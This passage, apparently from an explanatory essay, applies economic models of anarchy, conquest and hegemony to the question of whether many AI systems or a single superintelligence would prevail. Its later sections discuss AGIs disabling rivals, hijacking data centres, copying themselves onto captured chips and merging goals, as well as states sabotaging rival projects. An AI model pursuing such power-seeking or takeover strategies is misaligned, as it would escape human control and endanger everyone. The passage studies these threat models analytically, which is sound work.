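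Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, reviews studies that come closer to separating the routes. One found more complex political institutions where people grew cereals, which are easy to store and tax, than where they grew roots and tubers. This fits the view that rulers set up states to extract a surplus. Another looked at places in ancient Mesopotamia where a river had changed course. The farmers left behind could irrigate only by working together, and they had become less attractive to predators. States formed in those places, which fits the view that states arise by agreement.

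Agreement can also be temporary. Several peoples of the North American Plains appointed a police force for the communal hunt, with the power to whip offenders and destroy their property. After the hunt, the tribe dispersed and the police force disbanded. A ruler with a permanent army is harder to remove, but the farmers in Baker and colleagues' model never have to remove one.

### Selling protection

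*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) also starts with peasants and bandits. In its simplest example, half the people become bandits and the peasants spend half their time on guard, as happens in Chand's model when people act separately. With 1,000 people, each able to produce 1 unit by farming full time, total output is 250 units and everyone earns 0.25.

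Guarding together is more efficient, since one lookout can warn a whole village. If everyone contributed the ideal amount, incomes in this example could rise to 0.39. But each villager would rather leave the watch to others, so with voluntary contributions incomes are 0.35 in groups of two, 0.27 in groups of ten and barely above 0.25 in groups of a hundred.

A ruler who hires full-time guards avoids this problem. He can get rid of all the bandits, but his own men can take the harvest as easily as the bandits could. The peasants therefore still earn 0.25, and he keeps the gain. His profit attracts other lords, who compete for peasants by force instead of offering them lower tribute, so each lord needs warriors as well as guards. The next table assumes that the peasants cannot leave, each lord needs four retainers to run his court, and the lords' contest has a decisiveness (m) of 1.

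| Arrangement | Peasants | Bandits | Guards and retainers | Warriors | Total output | Income of a peasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Self-governing villages of ten | 524 | 476 | 0 | 0 | 274 | 0.27 |
| One ruler | 796 | 0 | 203 | 0 | 398 | 0.25 |
| Eight competing lords | 504 | 0 | 158 | 330 | 252 | 0.25 |

Lords keep entering until one more would earn less than a peasant, which here happens with the ninth. By then output has fallen almost to its level in anarchy. The bandits have gone, but warriors, guards, retainers and lords now live off the peasants in about the same numbers as the bandits did. Konrad and Skaperdas prove that free entry has this result under fairly general conditions.

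Less decisive fighting would raise output only temporarily. If m fell to 0.5 and there were still eight lords, they would hire fewer warriors and the number of peasants would rise to 608. But each lordship would then be more profitable, so new lords would enter until there were 38 and output had fallen back to about 250.

Subjects can be worse off under several rulers than under none if organised soldiers are better than bandits at taking the harvest. In another of Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, a ruler with this advantage leaves each peasant with 0.15, and the peasants spend two-thirds of their time protecting what they have from him. Total output is also lower than in anarchy if his retainers make up more than a sixth of the population.

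Of the arrangements in the table, self-governing villages are the best for peasants, but Konrad and Skaperdas found no lasting equilibrium in which such villages survive among lords. Free riding keeps the villages small, and a small community with large neighbours has to spend too much per head on defence. Konrad and Skaperdas mention the city-states of ancient Greece and late medieval Italy as possible exceptions, though most inhabitants of those cities had no vote.

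Heldring describes a recent case of armed men turning to protection in the eastern Congo, where the central government had little control. In 2000 the price of coltan, a metal ore, rose sharply. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and protected the villages. Gold is easy to conceal, so when its price rose later, they settled where miners spent their earnings. Some of these groups issued visas. The groups themselves still lived in anarchy, since protection produces a single ruler only if something keeps competitors out.

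### Conquest and outside powers

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, explain why one power might rule a whole region for most of its history. In their basic model, two societies divide a fixed number of units of land, and at most one unit changes hands in each period. A society's force is its land multiplied by its state power, meaning the force it gets from each unit. Outsiders protected by seas, deserts or mountains can intervene on either side with a force A0, but nobody can attack them. Each society's security depends on the force ratio

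(A0 + own force) / (A0 + rival's force)

If the ratio is below a certain threshold, the society has a moderate chance, p, of losing a unit of land. Above the threshold, its chance of an upset is much smaller:

p × ε^(force ratio − threshold)

where ε (epsilon) is a small number.

Suppose two equally strong societies share ten units of land, each unit supports one unit of force, outsiders have a force of 1, ε is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. While both societies hold land, neither has a force ratio above 5, so each is as likely to lose the next unit as the other and the border moves at random. Eventually one side takes the last unit by chance. Its ratio jumps to 11, and its chance of losing land falls to a millionth of what it was.

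In Hirshleifer's unstable anarchy, hegemony arises because a power that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. In this example leads don't tend to grow, and hegemony prevails because it is much easier to enter than to leave. The share of time spent under hegemony depends on the outsiders, the only ones who can help a landless rebel.

| Force of the outsiders | Share of time under hegemony |
|---|---|
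| 1 | almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 99% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 2.2 | 44% |
| 2.5 or more | 18% |

When the outsiders have a force of 2.5, a quarter of the hegemon's strength, the hegemon loses its advantage. The remaining 18 per cent is due to chance, because two of the eleven possible divisions of the land give everything to one side.

Levine and Modica extend the result to any number of societies. If outsiders are weak and upsets are very rare, the region spends nearly all its time under the stable society with the most state power. Stability matters because a charismatic leader can persuade his followers to fight harder than is in their own interest, but their descendants will not keep it up. In a companion article, Levine and Modica (2013) state more precisely that the long-run winner is the strongest arrangement that people have an incentive to maintain. It is not usually the best to live under, since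 the taxes that maximise state power are higher than those that maximise welfare.

### How often one power has ruled

Levine and Modica compared the theory with the political history of several regions, including these three.

| Region | Period | Years | Share under hegemony | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to 2013 CE | 2,234 | 72% | 5 |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 1,617 | 87% | 2 |
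| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 1,201 | 84% | 2 |

Levine and Modica acknowledge two large exceptions, India and continental Europe after the fall of Rome, and attribute both to outsiders. Vikings raided Europe from homelands protected by the sea. England later intervened in continental wars on the weaker side, and eventually made this its explicit policy. Armies from Central Asia repeatedly invaded India across mountains and deserts that protected their homelands. Levine and Modica put Scandinavia's population at about 5 per cent of continental Europe's, England's at 8 per cent, and Central Asia's at 5 per cent of India's. Mongolia had well under 1 per cent of China's population, so they class China's outsiders as weak.

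The choice of dates raises all three percentages, because each series starts with the founding of a hegemony and ends with a hegemony still in place or just finished. China's begins in the year the Qin defeated their last rival. Adding the Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BCE, lowers the share from 72 to 64 per cent. Egypt's series stops just before four centuries of mostly divided rule, and including them would lower its share from 87 to 70 per cent.

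The figures also depend on what counts as hegemony. Levine and Modica date Parthian rule over Persia from 250 BCE, when the Parthians held only a corner of the region. The Parthians did not take Mesopotamia until 141 BCE, and counting from then reduces Persia's share to 75 per cent. Levine and Modica also count England as a hegemony on the island of Britain from 1066, although Scotland remained a separate kingdom for more than six centuries. With these corrections, China, Egypt and Persia still have long periods of unified rule, but division looks less like a brief exception.

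The explanation for Europe and India is harder to accept than the figures. If outsiders' force were proportional to their population, a people with 5 per cent of a region's population could remove the hegemon's advantage only if a hegemon with twenty times their force were still vulnerable. Outsiders may have been far stronger than their numbers suggest, as the Mongols certainly were, but then population is a poor guide to which regions had strong outsiders. The Mongols and the Manchus, both from beyond China's northern frontier, each conquered all of China, and their dynasties account for more than a fifth of its time under hegemony. But in the model, outsiders can only disrupt a hegemony, not establish one.

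### What later versions changed

Levine and Modica returned to the subject in a chapter of Bisin and Federico's *Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021). They still call hegemony the natural state of mankind, but estimate that it prevailed only about 37 per cent of the time in China, India and Europe over roughly two millennia before the industrial revolution. This average gives China and India each twice the weight of Europe. With the same weights, the chapter's table of historical periods gives about 36 per cent, based on 65 per cent for China, 27 for Europe and 11 for India.

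Some classifications also changed. The earlier paper classified Song China as a hegemony until 1127 and the Eastern Roman Empire as one for over four centuries, but the later table lists both as examples of a balance of power. The chapter is also inconsistent about India. Its text says there were no hegemonies there, but its table lists the Mughal Empire as one from 1526 to 1748.

The later theory adds institutions and military technology. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, distinguish extractive societies, which a military elite runs at the expense of merchants and producers, from inclusive ones, where the commercial elite has more say. An extractive hegemony emerges when outsiders are weak, and a balance of power when they are strong. That balance is extractive if fortifications are effective and can be inclusive if they are not. The cannon made walls less effective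 and so helped inclusive societies survive in Europe.

This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that siege artillery raises decisiveness and makes anarchy less stable. The difference lies in who gains from conquest. In the handbook chapter's version of the model, a military elite that conquers its neighbour collects transfers from two territories instead of one. The commercial elite of an inclusive society pays the same taxes before and after a conquest, so it has little reason to attack. A balance between two inclusive societies can therefore last even if neither has good walls.

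Of the 15 periods in the table, 14 fit the theory, and the exception is China under the Sui and Tang. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Levine and Modica already knew how each period had turned out when they judged whether its outsiders and fortifications were strong or weak. For example, they class the outsiders around Mughal India as weak, although the empire's founder came from Central Asia and a Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739.

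The chapter also considers outsiders who help whichever side is losing. If they step in only when that side is already very weak, or keep the division close to even, the border hardly moves. Between these extremes, each side can advance a long way before the other gets help, and the war drags on. Levine and Modica cite Vietnam, with 170 deaths a year per 100,000 people over 20 years, and contrast it with a "hot peace" in Korea, with 8 a year over 66 years. But most of the deaths in Korea occurred in three years of open war. If all of them did, the rate in those years would have been 176, about the same as in Vietnam.

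Political scientists have studied the same question without this model. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues compared eight premodern and non-European systems of states and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. This is consistent with Levine and Modica's claim that balancing often fails, but it does not support their stronger claim that hegemony is the natural state. Their own estimate of 37 per cent does not support that claim either.

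### Why hegemonies end

In Levine and Modica's model, a hegemony falls when its opponents have an unusual run of luck. Most revolts fail early, because the hegemon is strongest when it holds everything. A successful revolt has to win several times in quick succession, so the fall should be fast. Once no society is clearly dominant, land can change hands for a long time before a new hegemony forms.

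The end of the Qing dynasty in China followed this pattern. The dynasty survived decades of rebellions in the nineteenth century, one of which lasted 15 years, and then fell in less than a year in 1911. Warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders fought over the country for the next 35 years. The Communists held about a quarter of it in 1946 and nearly all of it by 1949. This is only one case, which Levine and Modica chose because it is well documented, so it is weak support for a general theory. Economic depression and foreign pressure had also been weakening the Qing for a century. To include such causes, Levine and Modica let a society's strength vary over time, so that its survival depends on how strong it is at its worst moments.

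Bad harvests can produce such moments. Baker and colleagues cite research that links the rise and fall of Egyptian kingdoms to changes in prosperity, including a collapse around 2180 BCE followed by looting and fighting between districts. The researcher they cite says this dark age lasted 20 or 25 years, while Levine and Modica count a break of 105 years in their Egyptian series. A country can evidently become fairly orderly again long before one ruler controls all of it.

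Heldring used a database of early societies to see what followed each one, starting with 143 polities and adding 156 successors. Half of the highly centralised polities had a highly centralised successor, while the rest gave way to something less centralised or disappeared. Moderately centralised polities were more likely to lose centralisation or disappear (50 per cent) than to become more centralised (30 per cent).

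These figures count successions, so a kingdom that lasted 500 years has the same weight as one that lasted 50. Heldring also left out large empires, and a polity can be highly centralised without dominating its region. The figures therefore do not measure how long hegemonies last, but they are evidence against the idea that centralised rule tends to stay once established.

### What law and divided power do

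A conqueror ends the contest among the former contenders, but ruling is itself a prize. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that an autocrat's income attracts constant challenges from inside and outside the realm. A ruler who may not last has reason to take what he can now. Even a secure ruler may hold back development, because rich merchants might demand a share of power. President Mobutu of Zaire reportedly advised the president of Rwanda not to build roads, because rebels could use them to reach the capital.

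An autocrat also cannot bind his successor, so even if a king respects his subjects' land, they have no guarantee that the next king will. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge that older monarchies had some restraints, including customary law and nobles with their own armies. The nobles' armies could restrain the king only because he did not have a monopoly of force, which left civil war possible.

A simple model shows what subjects gain from secure property. Two parties have a combined income of 200, of which the law protects a fraction σ (sigma), half of it belonging to each. They arm to bargain over the rest and divide it according to the ratio of their forces, with m equal to 1. Each then spends

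(1 − σ) × 200 / 4

on arms. With no protection, each spends 50 and ends up with 50, as in the guns-and-butter model. If the law protects 80 per cent of income, each spends 10 and ends up with 90. As in the earlier bargaining models, a custom of dividing part of the income equally would reduce arming further. The model takes σ as given and leaves out the expense of courts and police, so it overstates the gain.

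It also leaves open why a state strong enough to protect property would not seize it. Skaperdas and Vaidya answer that modern states combine a strong central government with limits on whoever runs it. Premodern states typically spent less than 5 per cent of national income, and modern ones spend far more, so the danger of abuse is greater. But a government cannot easily take a particular person's land if it needs a legislature's consent to tax, faces independent judges and works through officials who must follow rules. England's Parliament took most of the seventeenth century to develop even the beginnings of an effective check on the Crown.

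Dividing power in this way also makes office less valuable to capture, because its holder can take less. People who would once have fought for the throne can compete for seats in a legislature or take their rivals to court. This is still conflict in Skaperdas and Vaidya's sense, since each side spends resources to defeat the other. They cite an estimate that persuasion, including advertising, litigation and lobbying, made up as much as 30 per cent of the American economy in 2012. Some of that spending is as wasteful as spending on arms, but some gives voters, judges and customers useful information. A party that loses a lawsuit or an election usually survives to try again, so one defeat is much less likely to decide all later contests.

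## Whether many AI agents would persist or one would prevail

Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up a question close to Hirshleifer's. If AI systems surpass people at nearly every mental task, a level these writers call superintelligence, will one system or several shape the future? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. The outcome is unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, through cooperation or conflict.

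The main works on AI polarity do not test whether Hirshleifer's two conditions, decisiveness below 1 and sufficient income, hold for AI systems. Applying them to AI is therefore an inference from his model. Nobody has estimated m or s, so their values in the examples are assumptions.

### Singletons

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could meet this definition, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced on the rest.

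A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. The idea is therefore broader than hegemony in Hirshleifer's model, where one contender holds nearly all the contested resources. A billion AI agents could persist, and still trade and quarrel, under a singleton that only stopped them from seizing one another's computers, but they would no longer be in anarchy.

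Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation-states and international organisations. Heldring's data on the successors of early centralised polities fit this trend less well. Bostrom also expected that better surveillance would make a singleton easier to establish, while cryptography could make some kinds harder.

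### Who the contenders would be

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, so we first have to decide what counts as one contender. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman (2016) assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate so well that they amount to a single agent, which would make all copies that share a goal one contender.

But copies of the same model don't necessarily share a goal. If one copy guards a bank's computers and another works for a thief, they are opponents. Agents built on different developers' models could act as one contender if they had the same goal and trusted each other. A useful test of whether two agents are one contender is whether one would hand over its computing power whenever the other could make better use of it.

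How much copies of an AI fight depends on how many separate contenders they form. Suppose 10,000 copies share a fixed supply of computing power, and the decisiveness of conflict, m, is 0.5. If they form two equal groups with different goals, each group spends 33 per cent of its resources on fighting. If every copy is a separate contender, each spends about 50 per cent.

Firms and states raise a different difficulty, which is whether anyone has authority over them.

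| Candidate | When it is a separate contender |
|---|---|
| One copy of a model | Its goals conflict with those of other copies, and nobody can overrule it |
| All copies of a model | They share a goal and act independently of their developer |
| A firm | No government can stop it from using force |
| A state | It controls the firms and data centres on its territory |

The governments of two rival countries are in anarchy, but two AI firms in the same country are not, as long as their government can enforce its laws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a third situation, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody controls them.

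### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start with artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that make plans and seek power. Any rival might obstruct an AGI's plans, so the first AGI has a reason to disable the others as soon as it can. The second AGI expects this, so it has a reason to prepare a defence. In the basic model, an attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defence and fails against one that has.

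The outcome then depends on how long an attack takes to prepare (AT), how long a defence takes (DT), and how far the second AGI lags behind the first (LT). One AGI prevails if

AT < DT + LT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15. The defence is ready on day 25, so both AGIs survive. If the lag were 25 days, the defence would be ready on day 35, which is too late. The time an AGI needs to become capable of attack or defence doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

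The first AGI therefore wins if attack is quicker than defence, even with no lag, or if the lag is longer than the attack, however quick the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes half as long. With the probabilities they choose for this person, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 per cent. With average values of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and little uncertainty about each, the chance is only 0.3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, but they also argue provisionally that attack is probably quicker than defence and that the lag is probably longer than the attack.

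They then let the AGIs choose whether to attack. If an AGI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40, it attacks when its chance of success is above one third. If a failed attack is worth nothing, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. Sanctions and retaliation can therefore preserve a multipolar world even when an attack would probably succeed. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead is also less likely to attack, because an unknown leader may strike it during its preparations.

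More rivals make complete victory harder. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals has only a 35 per cent chance of beating all ten, if the results are independent. If all ten run the same software, a single flaw may expose them all, and the chance could stay close to 90 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect diversity among AGIs to favour a multipolar outcome. But they do not consider that an attacker could use the first victim's computers against the second, as the rulers in Dziubiński and colleagues' model use conquered kingdoms.

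Their model does not use Hirshleifer's conditions. They cite his 1989 article on contest success functions and suggest in a footnote that the ratio or difference form could replace their all-or-nothing rule, with computing power as the measure of effort. Their contest has only one round and no resource base to support another, so a lead cannot grow from round to round. It also has no minimum income. Both theories concern when an early advantage becomes permanent.

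One way to convert a lag in time into a ratio of forces, based on the footnote, is to assume that capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's forces are then 2^(lag/doubling time) times its rival's. The table gives the leader's chance of winning when its rival is three months behind.

| Doubling time | Ratio of forces | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 52% | 54% | 59% |
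| 6 months | 1.41 | 54% | 59% | 67% |
| 3 months | 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 month | 8 | 74% | 89% | 98% |

A three-month lead can thus mean almost nothing or almost certain victory, depending on the pace of progress. Falling behind is even more dangerous when progress accelerates. In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drives most of its own improvement.

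### Whether a leader could seize its rivals' computers

Computing power takes the place of land in this contest. An AI system needs chips to do research and plan attacks, so captured chips could support the next attack. In Hoffman's model of growth through conflict, a stronger agent conquers a weaker one when the resources it expects to gain are worth more than the effort. He notes that conquest is less attractive among people because much of a person's productive ability cannot be taken from them. An AI, however, could fill captured computers with copies of itself. It would not need a garrison to control a hostile population, so it would avoid an important limit on human conquerors.

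But a hacker's control of a data centre may not last, because the owner can cut the power and reinstall the software. Hoffman adds that other agents could punish the thief, and that potential victims could arrange for their hardware or algorithms to become useless if captured. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them or moves them to a forbidden country. The proposal is meant to stop smuggling, but such chips would also be worth less to a conqueror. If half of all computing power were permanently out of reach in this way, the earlier result for mountain strongholds implies that an even division would be stable up to m = 2.

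In software security, more effort by both attacker and defender can help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability e, which rises with effort. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number 100 × e × (1 − e). That is about 1 flaw when e is 1 per cent, 25 when it is 50 per cent and about 1 again when it is 99 per cent.

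Highly capable AI might bring software close to the defender's end of this range. But one flaw may be enough for an attacker, and even at 99 per cent there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains open. Known flaws can also go unrepaired. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave them in place for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's developer has gone out of business.

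An advantage for attackers is also different from high decisiveness. If every contender can wreck the others' data centres but none can take them over, attack is easy, but nobody can turn a lead in chips into a larger one. The ability to destroy computing power is enough for deterrence, but a contender must be able to seize it to become dominant through conquest.

### What attack and defence would cost

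Defending a large data centre against a state would be very expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long as normal construction and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. By contrast, spying on most AI companies requires only an unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging service.

Destruction limits what a winner can gain. Suppose a leader has 60 per cent of all computing power and is certain to win a war. If the war destroys more than 40 per cent of the total, the leader ends up with less than it had. It could not expect an immediate gain, but it might still attack to escape a future threat, as some forward-looking rulers do.

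When someone steals a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, the victim keeps its copy and the thief gets another. In the contest over land, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss. A laggard has more to gain from stealing weights than a leader does, so Hoffman includes espionage among the ways to keep one project from getting too far ahead.

The viability minimum, y, for an AI contender would be the computing power and electricity it needs to keep at least one copy running. If y is small, many contenders could survive. With 100 units of computing power and m = 0.5, there is room for 50 contenders that need 1 unit each, or 500 that need a tenth of a unit. But copying an AI takes few resources, and each copy that acquires its own goals is a new entrant, so the number could rise until every contender earned barely enough to keep running.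 If an AI can no longer pay for electricity, its files can be stored until someone restarts it, but it cannot defend anything in the meantime, so it drops out as a contender.

Limiting AGIs' access to resources might preserve a multipolar outcome by slowing attacks down. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time and a defence takes 50 but starts 51 units after the attack, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarcity makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready after 126. Slowing both in proportion helps only if attack takes longer than defence to begin with, and they consider it fairly likely that defence takes longer.

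### Returns to computing power and research

Under the ratio form, a lead in computing power shrinks only if m × s is below 1, where s measures how force grows with resources. Some features of AI suggest that s is close to 1 or higher. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, and the model costs the same to develop whether a thousand copies run or a million. Copies that exchange information directly may also lose less force to misunderstood orders than an army does. Training has diminishing returns, though, because each further reduction in a model's error requires multiplying the computing power used.

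A more capable AI may also be better at improving AI, so research adds a second feedback. Suppose capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, and one project starts with twice its rival's capability. The table shows the leader's advantage when the rival's capability has quadrupled.

| Returns to capability (r) | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage after the rival has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
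| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |

The threshold is again 1, although this example involves no fighting. At exactly 1, both projects grow exponentially and the ratio between them stays constant, but the absolute gap widens. The leader's chance of winning a conflict would stay the same under the ratio form but approach certainty under the difference form.

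### The case for persistence

If r is below 1, early leads matter less and less. There is some reason to expect this. Models have improved steadily while the computing power and the number of people devoted to them have grown very fast, which suggests that each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. (Progress in chips is a partial counterexample, since computing power per chip grew exponentially for decades.)

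Physical limits slow the feedback further. Even an AI that thinks of improvements quickly has to train its successor, and new chips, power plants and data centres take months or years to build. If training takes four months, a project with a three-month lead is less than one generation ahead. It would have to use this lead to gain control of its rivals before they caught up. Winning elections or buying up the market would take too long, so a sudden cyberattack is the most plausible route, and rivals can prepare for one.

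Rivals can also form alliances. If m is above 1, a leader that could defeat any one of them might lose to several together. AI systems could negotiate an alliance in seconds, and they might foresee better than human governments have what a growing leader would eventually do to them. But they would still need to agree on who the threat was. If the attacker could hide its aims, fast communication would not remove the doubt that keeps bystanders passive in Che and colleagues' model.

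Good computer security makes it more likely that many AI agents would persist, whatever their intentions. The defences that stop a hostile AI from breaking into its rivals' computers also stop a benevolent AI from disarming the hostile one.

### The case for consolidation

A small lead could be enough for one project to prevail if automated research greatly speeds up progress. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. If one project reached this stage three months before its rival, then by the time the rival caught up to that stage, the first would be ahead by 30 months of progress at the old pace.

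Copying would also remove much of what has protected human anarchies. Free riding can keep Hausken's groups stable above the usual threshold, but copies that share one goal have no reason to free ride, so together they would be very close to a single contender.

Consolidation can also happen without a war. Hoffman suggests that a stronger agent could offer to merge goals with a weaker one. If the weaker agent held 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one could alter itself to devote up to 30 per cent of those resources to the weaker one's goals. Both would avoid the waste of fighting, and together they would form a larger contender. An AI might be able to make such a promise credible by rewriting its own desires, which people cannot do.

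Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargains between AGIs would hold, because the stronger one could take a concession and attack later anyway. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a possible remedy, in which AI systems read one another's code to check in advance whether a partner will keep its word. The essay presents this as a way for many agents to cooperate, but it could also help a few eliminate the rest, because binding promises would remove the fear of betrayal that protects the weakest state in Niou and Ordeshook's balance of power. If all the AIs bound themselves to protect one another, the weakest would be safe, but an arrangement strong enough to guarantee this would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Hoffman acknowledged in reply to a reader that the line between a cooperative multipolar world and a singleton is blurred.

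The most general argument for consolidation is that it may be permanent, so it would need to happen only once. Hoffman assumes that a singleton would be permanent, and Bostrom thinks it might be. Levine and Modica's theory also suggests this, because a power that ruled the whole Earth would have no outsiders to fear. If so, even a 1 per cent chance of consolidation each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. But the annual chance could fall towards zero before anyone prevailed if defences improved during the years of competition.

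The argument about merger depends less on the values of m and r than the others do. An anarchy could be stable against conquest and still end because its members preferred to combine.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If the rival controlled the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI might destroy everyone. Expecting sabotage, no state would attempt such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

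A state could begin with espionage and then corrupt a rival's training data or cause its chips to fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the rival's data centre, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Its last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep a limited attack from growing into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

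This kind of deterrence does not depend on m being below 1. It resembles the models in which war destroys so much that nobody gains by starting one, except that the destruction falls on the project that would have created the decisive lead. If it works, it preserves anarchy among states and may also delay any superintelligence that could itself become a contender.

The size of the prize makes deterrence difficult. Suppose that control of superintelligence is worth ten times what the project costs, and that an undisturbed project has an even chance of success. If sabotage were the only retaliation, a state would go ahead unless it expected the sabotage to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Sabotage also mostly causes delay, since the scientists keep their knowledge and can start again from a backup.

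Years before this proposal, Hoffman raised several objections to suppressing a leading project. Rivals have to detect the project early enough. Blocking the fastest path may divert effort to a slower one that is harder to see. A project that survives a first attack may hurry and neglect safety. Early detection would get harder as research accelerated, because at ten times the present pace, a stage that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

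A standoff may also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rival powers might launch a catastrophic first strike if they merely believed that someone was close to taking over. Nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold because a launch is easy to recognise, but a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence when an AI research programme had become intolerable. Inspections would help, but they require cooperation from the states that deterrence is supposed to restrain.

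### Current evidence on leads and returns

Leads between the top developers have so far been temporary. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared developers on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. If OpenAI's early advantage had strongly accelerated its later progress, Anthropic should have found it much harder to catch up.

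This is only one change of leader, and test scores do not measure the ability to attack a rival or resist one. Developers may also have stronger models that they use only internally. The cause of the second acceleration matters more for the future. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) summarises a report by the evaluation group METR. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress in AI research had about doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to Anthropic's own use of AI. invertedpassion cautions that METR had to leave out important data and that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had an interest in showing rapid progress.

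nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. In that case the gain came from a method that others can adopt, and leads should keep closing. If METR is right, each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, and a developer that kept up twice its rival's pace would gain a year of the rival's progress every year.

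Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a laggard can fall behind. A contender with enough chips can start from the latest release without repeating the research behind it, though these models don't help a contender that lacks chips. As long as developers keep publishing them, a contender that can run them will be no further behind in software than the best open models are behind the best closed ones.

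OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers more direct evidence on returns to automated research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

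That unevenness limits the gain in speed. Suppose AI can do 79 per cent of the work in one half of a project and 25 per cent in the other half. Even if the AI did its share instantly, people would still need 48 per cent of the original time, so the project would go only about twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also lists hard-to-automate tasks, along with computing power, as possible limits on progress. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which favours developers with a lot of money or chips.

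None of these figures gives a value for r, because estimating r requires comparing research output with the effort behind it, which is difficult. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but computing power had also increased substantially, so nobody can tell how much the agents contributed.

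The computer scientist Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is far from an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks and to remain the bottleneck. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with projections from standard tests. The projected length of tasks AI can reliably handle is 33 times the length it handles in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google.

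This evidence favours persistence at present, but success rates doubled in seven months, which is a reason not to extrapolate far. The people running AI companies may also change the pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If only the leading company did so, its rivals would narrow the gap.

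### Why market shares are weak evidence

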